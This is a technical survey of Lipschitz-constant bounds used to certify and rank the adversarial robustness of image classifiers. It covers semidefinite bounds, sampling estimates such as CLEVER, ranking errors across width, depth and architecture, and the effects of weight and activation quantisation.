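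A badly chosen attack can miss far more adversarial examples than a well-chosen one. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that PGD did not work well when it maximized the hinge loss, which stops changing once the margin is large enough. The paper's PGD attacks therefore maximized cross-entropy, even against networks trained with the hinge loss. Complete verification, which determines exactly whether each input is robust, could separate the attack's error from the bound's, but mostly on small networks.

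### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Each hidden ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear in any region of inputs where none of them switches. Finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the region where the network is steepest.

There are far too many on-off patterns to check one by one, as with the alignment term, but a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The difficulty is that the choices interact. For a network with one hidden layer and a single score, the paired bound for ℓ∞ is the largest value of

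$$\sum_i \sum_j t_j\,W_{ij}\,v_i\,s_i,$$

where W holds the first layer's weights and v the second layer's, each s is 0 or 1 for a neuron that is off or on, and each t is −1 or 1 for an input that the attacker lowers or raises. Whether it pays to switch a neuron on depends on the signs of the input changes, and the best signs depend on which neurons are on.

Raghunathan and colleagues note that the problem resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Computing the true Lipschitz constant also requires knowing which patterns some input can produce, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that this computation is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues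 also cite a result by Jordan and Dimakis that rules out efficient approximation, under a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

These results concern the hardest networks, so they don't rule out computing exact Lipschitz constants for particular small ones. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP uses integer programming to compute these constants for ReLU networks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

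Another approach is to estimate the constant by sampling. CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues describe, measures the gradient at many random points near an input and fits a statistical distribution to the largest values to estimate the maximum. This takes little enough computation to use on large networks, but the estimate may be too low, so it can't certify robustness. It can still help show how loose a bound is.

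### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programming is a compromise between the plain product and the exact constant. It optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, and standard software solves such problems reliably when they aren't too large.

Raghunathan and colleagues applied it to the sum above. They rewrite every unknown as −1 or 1, so that the sum depends only on products of pairs of unknowns, and put these products into a matrix. A matrix built from actual values of −1 and 1 has 1s on its diagonal, no negative eigenvalues and rank one. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so they drop it. The maximum can then only rise, which keeps the bound valid. By Grothendieck's inequality, a classical result about such sums, it rises by a factor of less than 1.79. If the bound is still very loose, most of the looseness must therefore come from elsewhere, such as patterns that no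 input produces.

They compared this bound with simpler ones based on the spectral and Frobenius norms, using five MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Each bound is an upper limit on the share of test images that an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 could make the network misclassify. The spectral bound uses the hidden layer's spectral norm and the conversion factor of √784. The Frobenius bound is the same except that it uses the larger Frobenius norm, so it can never be tighter.

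The semidefinite bound was tighter than both on all five networks, but its distance from the PGD result varied widely. It was fairly close for a network trained with a Frobenius norm penalty, which PGD fooled easily. It was far above the attack result for an adversarially trained network, on which PGD caused only 11% error. Computing the bound took about 10 minutes per pair of classes, or about 8 hours for all 45 pairs on each network.

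Training against a bound can make it much tighter, but the benefit may not carry over to other bounds. For a network trained to keep the semidefinite bound low, PGD attacks caused 15% error, while the semidefinite bound was 35% and a bound based on linear programming was 99%. For a network trained on the linear programming bound, PGD attacks caused 22% error, while that bound was 26% and the semidefinite bound was 93%. A network trained without either bound in mind and then compressed may well be closer to the 93% and 99% cases.

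*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) presents LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming to bound the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of networks with many layers. If a ReLU neuron's input changes by p and its output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, so q(p − q) is never negative. LipSDP multiplies this expression by a non-negative number λ for each neuron, adds the results, and searches for the values of λ that prove the smallest Lipschitz bound.

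The network for |x| shows how such a proof works. Let the input change by a and the outputs of the two neurons by q₁ and q₂. With both λs equal to 1, the squared change in the network's output is

$$(q_1+q_2)^2 = a^2 - (a-q_1+q_2)^2 - 2q_1(a-q_1) - 2q_2(-a-q_2).$$

None of the terms after a² can increase the total, because the first is the negative of a square and the other two are −2 times the neurons' non-negative expressions. So the output never changes by more than a, and the bound is exactly 1.

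LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate λ for each neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer to save time. The table compares them with the other ℓ2 bounds on three of the examples above, with a ReLU between the two diagonal layers.

| Bound | Two diagonal layers | Absolute value of x | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| SeqLip formula | 45.8 | 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 50.5 | 1 | 2 |
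| LipSDP-Neuron | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| True constant | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the diagonal example, the best λ is 1 for one neuron and 100 for the other. LipSDP-Layer has to use the same λ for both, so its bound is about five times too high. No method improves on the plain product in the last column, because they all let each neuron's slope take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the other neurons.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. They also report that its bounds almost equal the true Lipschitz constant. The evidence for this is weaker, because they use the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on that constant, which isn't valid for every ReLU network. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(x)) is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of its weights is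 −1, which has norm 1.

LipSDP's running time grows quickly with width. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and more than 12 minutes for 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds and 8 minutes for the same two sizes. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the layers into groups of five, bounded each group and multiplied the results. A network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. But splitting brings back some of the original looseness, because multiplying the bounds again assumes that each group's worst case feeds into the next group's worst case.

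### Bounds for one neighbourhood

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) addresses both the running time and the looseness that comes from covering inputs far from the data. It replaces the large semidefinite program with a series of small ones, one per layer, and passes a matrix summarising the earlier layers from each step to the next. The running time therefore grows only in proportion to depth, and the network does not have to be split into separate groups.

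The method also identifies which neurons can switch on or off near a given input. Suppose a neuron's input is 0.8 at the centre of the neighbourhood and changes by at most 3 times the length of a perturbation. Within a radius of 0.1, it stays between 0.5 and 1.1, so the ReLU is always on and its slope is 1. Within a radius of 0.5, it could range from −0.7 to 2.3, so the slope could be 0 or 1. Fixing more slopes makes the bound tighter. If the neighbourhood is so small that no neuron can switch, the network is linear there and its Lipschitz constant equals the norm of its gradient.

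Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on a randomly generated network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each and leaky ReLU activations. The product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰ and the gradient norm at the chosen input was 0.0015, so the product overstated the sensitivity at that point by a factor of about 20 trillion. It may overstate the global constant by much less, since the network could be steeper elsewhere. As they reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3,125, the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm. The bound from the most accurate version of the method fell sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster version did so at 1/125.

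The older methods were too slow even on much smaller networks. With 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip did not finish within the ten-minute limit even for five layers. Its greedy search is faster but does not guarantee a valid upper bound. For networks with 30 to 70 layers, LipSDP without splitting exceeded a one-hour limit. The accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local generally took about as long as LipSDP-Neuron with splitting, or less, while using one processor core instead of three. In one 40-layer network, its bound was more than ten million times lower, but this gap reflects two differences, because the LipSDP bound was global and was computed by splitting the network. The fastest version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local takes almost no time because it uses a formula at each layer instead of a semidefinite program, but its bounds are looser.

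The gains were far smaller on a trained network. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one normally and one with a penalty on its gradients. The product of norms for the network trained with the penalty was 236, which certifies a radius of only 0.03 for an input with a margin of 10. Their local bounds increased the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14. A local bound is valid only within its neighbourhood, so it can't certify a radius larger than the neighbourhood's.

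They also compared the local bounds with attacks at eight ℓ2 budgets from 1/256 to 1/2, recording how often PGD succeeded on the test set and computing local bounds around 20 images at the same radius. At every budget, the network with the gradient penalty had a lower average bound, and PGD succeeded against it less often. This agreement is weak evidence that the bound tracks vulnerability to attack, because there were only two networks and the penalty directly reduces the gradients that the bound limits. Neither network was compressed.

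### The true constant of random networks

Mathematicians can estimate the true global Lipschitz constant of networks with random weights without computing it for each network. The results show how the plain product of layer norms becomes looser as width and depth increase.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) study random ReLU networks with a single output in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*. They scale the weights so that each hidden layer, including its ReLU, preserves the squared length of a signal on average. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the true ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is then very likely to be within a fixed factor of √d, however many neurons the layer has.

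The product of norms grows with the number of neurons. With 784 inputs, it is about 180 for 10,000 hidden neurons and about 1,450 for a million, while the true constant stays on the order of 28. The extra neurons lengthen the vector of output weights, but an input perturbation can't move all the neurons in the direction that would exploit the added length.

Depth makes a much larger difference. A wide, square weight matrix with this scaling has a spectral norm of about 2.83, although the layer doesn't lengthen a typical signal at all. Going from one hidden layer to ten therefore multiplies the product by 2.83⁹, or about 11,600. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) prove that the true constant of a sufficiently wide network with L hidden layers and no biases is within a fixed factor of

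$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}.$$

This expression grows by a factor of only 1.8 from one hidden layer to ten. With typical random biases, the upper limit grows roughly with the square root of depth, still far more slowly than the product.

In the theorem for networks without biases, "sufficiently wide" means a width of at least some constant times dL⁶ ln(eL). If that constant were 1, a network with 784 inputs and ten hidden layers would need about 2.6 billion neurons per layer. Geuchen and colleagues' earlier upper limit applies to much narrower networks but, like the product, grows exponentially with depth. The theory shows that the product can be extremely loose in very wide networks, but doesn't establish how loose it is at ordinary widths or after training.

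Dirksen and colleagues also find that the ℓ∞ constant of the random networks is larger than the ℓ2 constant by a factor of order √d, so converting an ℓ2 bound to an ℓ∞ bound by multiplying it by √d adds little slack. The factor is this large because the gradient is spread over all the inputs, as it is for a linear score with equal weights. The same conversion would be looser for a pruned network that relies on only a few of its inputs.

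## When does the bound rank networks wrongly?

A norm-based bound is most likely to rank networks wrongly when they differ in width, depth, architecture or training method. Any of these differences can change how loose the bound is by more than it changes the network's vulnerability. The correlation of 0.947 came from networks that shared a width, a depth and a task, so that test mostly avoided this problem.

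### Networks of different width

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, using ten widths of each. They attacked each network with PGD at several ℓ2 budgets, up to 1.5 for the MLPs, 3.0 for the CNNs and 0.3 for the ResNets. In all three architectures, wider networks made fewer errors under attack, even when the extra width no longer improved clean accuracy.

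Earlier studies disagreed about whether large networks are more robust, and Gupta and colleagues suspected that failed attacks were to blame. Their own PGD attack took 100 steps of size 0.001, which looks short for the largest budget, since moving every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.001 in the same direction at each step would give a perturbation of length only 2.8. But they found the same trend with AutoAttack, which adjusts its own step sizes, and a tool that checks gradient attacks for six known kinds of failure found none.

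Gupta and colleagues then compared robustness with two estimates of the Lipschitz constant. The product of layer norms did not decrease meaningfully as the networks grew, so it did not reflect the greater robustness of the wide ones. A lower estimate based on sampled inputs matched robust accuracy for the MLP and the ResNet, but not for the CNN, although wider CNNs were also more robust. One possible reason is that a Lipschitz estimate does not account for the margin. A wider CNN could be just as sensitive to input changes but classify images by a larger margin.

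In other experiments the product of norms does change with width. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained CNNs of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Both the product and a sampled lower bound rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak in an upper bound for convolutional networks and ResNets. Both studies found that the bound followed error or loss on clean test images, which doesn't show that it follows vulnerability to attack.

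Theoretical results often predict the opposite. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that an upper bound for networks with random Gaussian weights grows with width, and notes that this conflicts with the finding that adversarial training needs large networks. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) argues that even the local Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to the square root of the width, and its measurements also show an increase. That argument relies on a theory in which very wide networks stay close to their starting weights. Khromov and Singh found that such networks can move far from those weights. In one with 65,536 neurons per hidden layer, the sampled lower bound grew by a factor of 40 during training. The 2020 paper also studies adversarially trained networks, unlike the work by Gupta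 and colleagues, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Gupta and colleagues trained each network separately, whereas a pruned network inherits its weights from a larger one. Removing neurons from a trained network can never raise the product of norms, but training a narrower network from scratch could raise or lower it. Their result is therefore a reason for caution when using the bound to compare a pruned network with a small one trained from scratch. It is weaker evidence about how the bound ranks a series of pruned copies of one network.

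Width affects the bound by Barsbey and colleagues more directly, because the bound contains the square root of the layer's width, h. Suppose an engineer prunes a square layer from 1,200 neurons to 300 by setting the rest of the matrix to zero. Deleting the zeros changes neither the network's output nor the layer's nonzero singular values, but it cuts h to a quarter and so halves the bound for that layer. Two copies of the same compressed network can therefore get different bounds depending on how the engineer stores them, even though the plain product of norms is the same for both.

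### The scale of the scores

Scaling up the output layer raises the bound without changing any prediction, as in the earlier examples with doubled weights. Multiplying the layer's weights and any biases by 10 also multiplies the bound on the rise in loss by 10, but leaves robust accuracy unchanged at any budget. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore consider the Lipschitz constant of the scores uninformative on its own.

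For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −4), a perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 can change an input's score of 2 by at most 1.5.

| Quantity | Original weights | Weights times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 2 | 20 |
| Score under attack | 0.5 | 5 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| Bound on the rise in loss | 1.5 | 15 |
| Margin divided by Lipschitz constant | 0.4 | 0.4 |

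Multiplying the weights by 10 raises the bound tenfold, but the actual rise in loss almost disappears for an input that the attack does not fool. For an input that the attack does fool, the rise in loss grows, from 0.66 to 5.01 in the earlier example of a score that falls from 1 to −0.5. Average rise in loss can therefore rank two networks differently even if they give identical answers, and so can a bound that tracks it perfectly.

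Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant solves the scaling problem, because rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor. For a classifier with one score, the result is the certified radius from the first section, which is a distance in the input space. The ratio also corrects the ranking in the earlier pruning example. The margin shrank by a larger factor than the norm did, so the ratio drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and correctly ranks the pruned classifier as more fragile.

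Von Berg and colleagues average this ratio over a dataset. If the Lipschitz constant is exact or an upper bound, the result can't exceed the true average distance to the decision boundary. They tested it on fully connected networks with eight hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. The ratio rose with width, as did the average distance at which attacks first changed the prediction. Ordinary weight norms changed differently with width and tracked test accuracy less closely than the ratio did.

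This is encouraging, but they estimated the Lipschitz constant with an earlier version of Xu and Sivaranjani's method, which usually gives a much tighter bound than the product of norms. Dividing the margin by that product may not work as well, since the margin can't correct for a product that becomes looser with width.

Two networks with the same average distance to the boundary can also differ in robust accuracy. Suppose every input to one network lies 0.4 from the boundary, while half the inputs to another lie at 0.1 and half at 0.7. Both average 0.4, but at a budget of 0.3 the first keeps all its correct answers and the second keeps only half. To compare robust accuracy at a given budget, one has to count the inputs whose ratio exceeds the budget.

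Von Berg and colleagues also give a reason why small networks might be fragile that doesn't involve weight norms. They prove, under assumptions about the data that include some unavoidable error, that a classifier needs at least on the order of n × d parameters to fit n training examples of dimension d almost perfectly while keeping its decision boundaries far from the inputs. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, n × d is about 47 million, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factors.

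### Depth, architecture and training method

Because looseness multiplies across layers, the product can make a deep network look far more sensitive than an equally sensitive shallow one. If each layer makes the product three times too high, a network with ten layers looks 243 times more sensitive than an equally sensitive one with five. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product and the sampled lower bound. In a small fully connected network on two-dimensional data, the gap was less than a factor of three, so comparing these two networks by their products would mostly compare their depths.

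Different architectures also need different formulas. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the norms of weight matrices to bound the size of the gradient for four architectures. The bound for VGG uses the product of these norms, while skip connections in ResNet add 1 to the product for each block. From these formulas, they rank DenseNet121 as the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. They call this ranking a theoretical trend and report that it largely agrees with their experiments.

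The formulas alone don't support that ranking. If every weight matrix had the same norm, VGG16 would have the smallest bound of the four because its formula has no added 1s, but Zhang and colleagues place it second from the bottom. Their ranking matches the number of layers or blocks they count in each network: 59 for DenseNet121, 16 for VGG16 and 12 for each of the other two. The transformer formula also omits the query and key matrices, although changing the input changes which parts of it the network attends to. Agreement with experiments on four architectures is weak support for a ranking derived this way.

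The training method can reverse the expected relationship between norms and robustness. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) compared four CNN architectures trained on CIFAR-10 normally and with three kinds of adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks had similar or larger layer norms than the normally trained ones. The norms were especially large in the adversarially trained ResNet and SENet, even though these were much more robust than their normally trained versions. Ranking the networks by layer norms would therefore have placed some of the most robust among the most fragile.

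The bound can also be wrong in the other direction. A strong penalty on the layers' ℓ∞ norms cut a ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 37.0% to 20.0%, while clean accuracy stayed near 93%. With a penalty one hundredth as strong, accuracy under the same attack was 38.9%.

Part of the mismatch may come from batch normalisation, which standard ResNets apply after each convolution. It divides the convolution's output by its typical spread. If the convolution's weights are ten times larger, the normalisation divides by ten times as much, and the network's answers stay essentially the same. Comparing only the convolutions' norms can therefore pick up differences in scale that have no effect. A proper product bound has to include the normalisation layers.

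Liang and Huang also prove that a network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero, as in the earlier example ReLU(−ReLU(x)) with larger weights. Compressing such a network could greatly reduce the product of its layer norms, but it can't make the function more robust.

### Pooling families of networks

A bound can rank networks correctly within each architecture but wrongly when a study plots several architectures together. In these invented results, someone prunes a shallow network and a deep one by the same amounts.

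| Network | Measured rise in loss | Bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, unpruned | 0.20 | 2 | 10 |
| Shallow, half pruned | 0.40 | 4 | 10 |
| Shallow, heavily pruned | 0.60 | 6 | 10 |
| Deep, unpruned | 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Deep, half pruned | 0.15 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Deep, heavily pruned | 0.30 | 300 | 1,000 |

The Spearman correlation between the bound and the measured rise is 1 within each family but −0.26 across all six networks. The bound is higher for every deep network than for any shallow one, which is the wrong order for eight of the nine deep-shallow pairs. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz bound would not help, because the scale of the scores isn't the problem here.

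Pooling networks from different families can also make a bad bound look good. Suppose the bound ranks three shallow networks in reverse order of vulnerability and does the same for three deep ones, but every deep network is more vulnerable and has a higher bound than every shallow one. The Spearman correlation is −1 within each family and 0.54 for all six networks together. The pooled figure would mislead someone choosing how heavily to prune a network, because that choice compares networks within one family.

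One could attack a single network from each family, calculate the looseness of its bound, and divide the other bounds in the family by that looseness. In the table, this gives all six measured values exactly. With real networks, it works only if looseness stays roughly constant within a family as compression increases. The corrected numbers are also no longer guaranteed limits.

### Sampling the slope instead of bounding it

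Khromov and Singh use a sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest gradient found at a set of training inputs. It can't exceed the true constant, and it avoids the looseness that comes from multiplying layer norms. In their two-dimensional example, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product of norms was 389.1. A dense search of a million points across the whole input space found 144.2, so sampling only the training inputs came within 6% of that value.

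Such a thorough search is impossible for images. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh instead blended the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients and measured the gradient at a million of these mixtures. The gradients tended to be larger, but by less than a factor of two. This suggests that the sampled value isn't far too low near real images, though a steep region could still lie between the points they tried. Using all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes almost as much computation as training a ResNet50, so they used a subset for that network.

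CLEVER, the sampling method mentioned earlier, divides the margin by its estimate of the steepest gradient near an input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, give the score for an attack aimed at class t as

$$\min\left(\frac{f_c(x)-f_t(x)}{L_t},\;R\right),$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class, $L_t$ is the estimated local Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, and R is the radius of the sampled region. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves CLEVER unchanged, because the margin and the slope grow together. If $L_t$ were a true upper bound, the score would be a certified radius.

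Weng and colleagues compared average CLEVER scores with the average length of the perturbations that a Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack needed.

| Network and target class | CLEVER score | Attack distance | Attack distance divided by CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, random class | 0.049 | 0.264 | 5.4 |
| Small CNN, least likely class | 0.057 | 0.310 | 5.4 |
| DenseNet-121, random class | 0.356 | 0.528 | 1.5 |
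| DenseNet-121, least likely class | 0.447 | 0.661 | 1.5 |

The small CNN classifies CIFAR images, and the DenseNet classifies ImageNet images. The ratio of attack distance to CLEVER score hardly changes within each network, but it is more than three times higher for the small CNN than for the DenseNet. CLEVER is far closer to the attack results than a typical product of norms is, but it may still wrongly rank networks from different families if their attack distances are similar.

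Goodfellow (2018) shows in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the estimate can fail badly. If each input number to a fragile network is first rounded to one of 255 levels, the output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradients CLEVER samples are then all zero, and it gives the network a very high score, although a perturbation that crosses a few rounding levels can fool the network much as before.

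This rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant, so one could object that CLEVER was never meant for it. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a steep but continuous ramp, which makes the constant finite. Sampling will still almost always miss the ramps. If a network has a single input number and the ramps take up a millionth of its range, 20,000 random samples have only about a 2% chance of hitting one. Goodfellow therefore argues that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

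Weng and colleagues reply that the person evaluating a network normally knows it contains a rounding step and can ignore that step when computing gradients. They tested this on the DenseNet by reducing the images from 8 bits per colour to 3. The CLEVER score for a random target class fell from 0.356 to 0.262, so the rounding did not make the network falsely appear robust. With JPEG compression, the score was 0.278.

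Their reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about, but Goodfellow also worried about failures that nobody notices. Sigmoid neurons, for example, can become so saturated that a computer rounds their gradients to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Gradient-based attacks can fail for the same reason, so a sampled estimate and an attack may agree closely because both have missed the same weakness. AutoAttack's gradient-free component is therefore a useful check in studies like that of Gupta and colleagues.

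Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change, instead of its scores. If $p_k$ is the probability of class k, they compute the Fisher information matrix

$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}$$

and take its spectral norm, averaged over a dataset. For a very small perturbation a, half of $a^{\top}F(x)\,a$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ. The spectral norm therefore describes the most damaging small change. The matrix has as many rows as the input has numbers, but its rank is at most the number of classes, so the norm is cheap to compute. Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation with vulnerability to attack on CIFAR, ImageNet and medical images.

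For a two-class linear classifier, the measure equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the weight vector, where p is the probability of the predicted class. A higher value means greater sensitivity. The measure is 2.6 for the classifier with weights (3, −4) at a score of 2 and 3.4 after pruning the smaller weight, so it correctly ranks the pruned classifier as more fragile.

Multiplying the original weights by 10 reduces the Fisher measure from 2.6 to about 0.000005, because the classifier becomes almost certain of its answer. The same change makes the norm-based bound ten times higher, but the true distance to the decision boundary stays at 0.4. Two compressed networks that differ in confidence can therefore get very different Fisher values even if they are equally easy to fool.

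## What happens to the bound and the attack when a network is quantised?

Quantising a network's weights usually changes a norm-based bound only slightly. Quantising its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, leaves the network with no finite Lipschitz constant. The bound then needs an extra term that doesn't shrink with the attack budget. Quantisation also spoils the gradients that most attacks follow, so low-bit networks have often looked robust under a standard attack and then failed under a slightly different one.

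### Rounding the weights

Quantising only the weights of a network changes their values but not the network's form, so the product of the layer norms is still a valid bound if the norms are computed from the rounded weights. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and it changes a layer's spectral norm by at most the spectral norm of the matrix of rounding errors. If the errors behave like independent random numbers, that limit is about 0.04 at 8 bits and 0.67 at 4 bits for a 300 by 300 layer with weights between −0.5 and 0.5.

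One-bit weights change the norms far more. If every weight in that layer is −1 or 1, the Frobenius norm is 300 and the spectral norm is at least 17.3. Binarised networks therefore usually rely on scaling factors or batch normalisation to keep their signals in range, and a proper bound must include these factors or the normalisation.

*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds a different quantity, how far quantisation moves a network's scores on a fixed input. The derivation replaces the layers with their quantised versions one at a time. It bounds the change each replacement causes, multiplies that bound by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, and adds up the results. If the total is small compared with the margin, quantisation alone can't change the prediction. The quantised network may still be easy to attack, because the original may be.

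### Rounding the activations

Suppose a quantiser Q rounds every activation to the nearest multiple of Δ, which makes the network a step function. With Δ = 0.05, Q turns 0.0249 into 0 and 0.0251 into 0.05, so a difference of 0.0002 grows by a factor of 250. This factor increases without limit as the two numbers approach the threshold from opposite sides.

The jump itself is limited, however. Rounding moves each of two numbers u and v by at most Δ/2, so

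$$|Q(u)-Q(v)| \le |u-v| + \Delta.$$

In a layer of h neurons, the rounding errors at each of the two inputs form a vector of length at most (Δ/2)√h. If $e_k$ is the limit on the difference after layer k, then

$$e_k = \|W_k\|\,e_{k-1} + \Delta\sqrt{h}.$$

In a network of three layers of width 100, each with spectral norm 2, an input budget of 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, each layer doubles the bound on the difference and rounding adds 0.5. The bound therefore grows from 0.1 to 0.7, then 1.9, then 4.3. Without quantisation it would be 0.8. Rounding accounts for the other 3.5, of which 2 comes from the first layer, because the next two layers each double its contribution.

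This 3.5 remains however small the budget is. If the third layer's outputs were the class scores, an input would need a margin above √2 × 3.5 ≈ 4.95 to get any certificate.

The next table uses the same three layers, with activations between 0 and 6 as in ReLU6, a common choice for quantised networks.

| Bits per activation | Step Δ | Limit on the output change |
|---|---|---|
| No quantisation | 0 | 0.8 |
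| 8 | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.095 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 140.8 |

Two lists of 100 numbers between 0 and 6 can't be more than 60 apart, so the 2-bit limit rules out nothing.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes every neuron sits beside a threshold. Suppose instead that the neurons are spread evenly between thresholds and the first layer changes each by 0.02, which makes a difference of length 0.2. With Δ = 0.05, about 40 of the 100 neurons cross a threshold and move by 0.05 each. The difference after rounding has a length of about 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 before rounding but less than half of the 0.7 the bound allows.

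### Certificates that allow for rounding

Uncompressed networks also round their calculations, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, deals with this in much the same way, by keeping the Lipschitz constant of the unrounded network and adding a separate allowance for rounding. A prediction gets a certificate at budget δ if, for every rival class,

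$$\text{margin} - L\,\delta - (E_{\text{clean}} + E_{\text{attacked}}) > 0.$$

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The E terms bound how far rounding can shift the margin at the clean input and at any input within the budget. They accumulate across layers as in the formula for $e_k$, except that each new error is proportional to the size of the numbers involved.

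With 32-bit numbers, the allowance lowered certified accuracy on MNIST only from 95.40% to 95.17% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, but on CIFAR-10 from 35.95% to 16.96% at a budget of 0.141. Murray used measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network to tighten the allowance, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52% and recovered more than half of that loss. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing.

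That failure doesn't automatically apply to 8-bit integer networks. The 16-bit calculation must allow for an error in each of the hundreds or thousands of additions that feed a neuron, whereas integer hardware normally adds exactly and rounds once at the end.

Murray also tested whether it is safe to ignore rounding. On three ordinary 32-bit networks, a PGD attack found no test image for which rounding made a certificate false at the standard budget. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy hardly changed and the Lipschitz bound stayed the same, but the attack now fooled the network on 24 of the 9,549 certified images. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, it succeeded on 370 certified images, or 7.9%. A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because the rounding error doesn't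 shrink with the budget.

*ProCerDCL* (2026) certifies networks with simulated 8-bit weights and activations, but only against random perturbations and with a stated probability. The certified radius was larger than the perturbation size an attack needed, with fitted slopes of 3.8 to 6.5 between the two. A valid worst-case certificate could never have a radius larger than a successful attack's perturbation. The result fits the much older finding that networks tolerate far more random noise than adversarial noise.

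### Error amplification and Defensive Quantization

Rounding can protect a network by erasing perturbations, but Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that it does so only when they are very small. They compared the first-layer activations of a Wide ResNet on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, dividing the difference by the length of the clean activations. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this relative difference at small ℓ∞ budgets but increased it above 3/255.

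A small perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, until rounding enlarges it instead of removing it. Lin and colleagues attribute the fragility of quantised networks to this error amplification. In a VGG-16, the relative difference caused by the perturbation grew with depth, and it grew more when the network used fewer bits.

Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, adds a training penalty that pushes $W^{\top}W$ towards the identity matrix, which keeps each layer's singular values near 1. In the three-layer example, reducing the norms from 2 to 1 would lower the limit from 4.3 to 1.6. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the Wide ResNet with quantised activations, on clean CIFAR-10 images and under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at 8/255.

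| Precision | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Norm penalty, clean | Norm penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 bit | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

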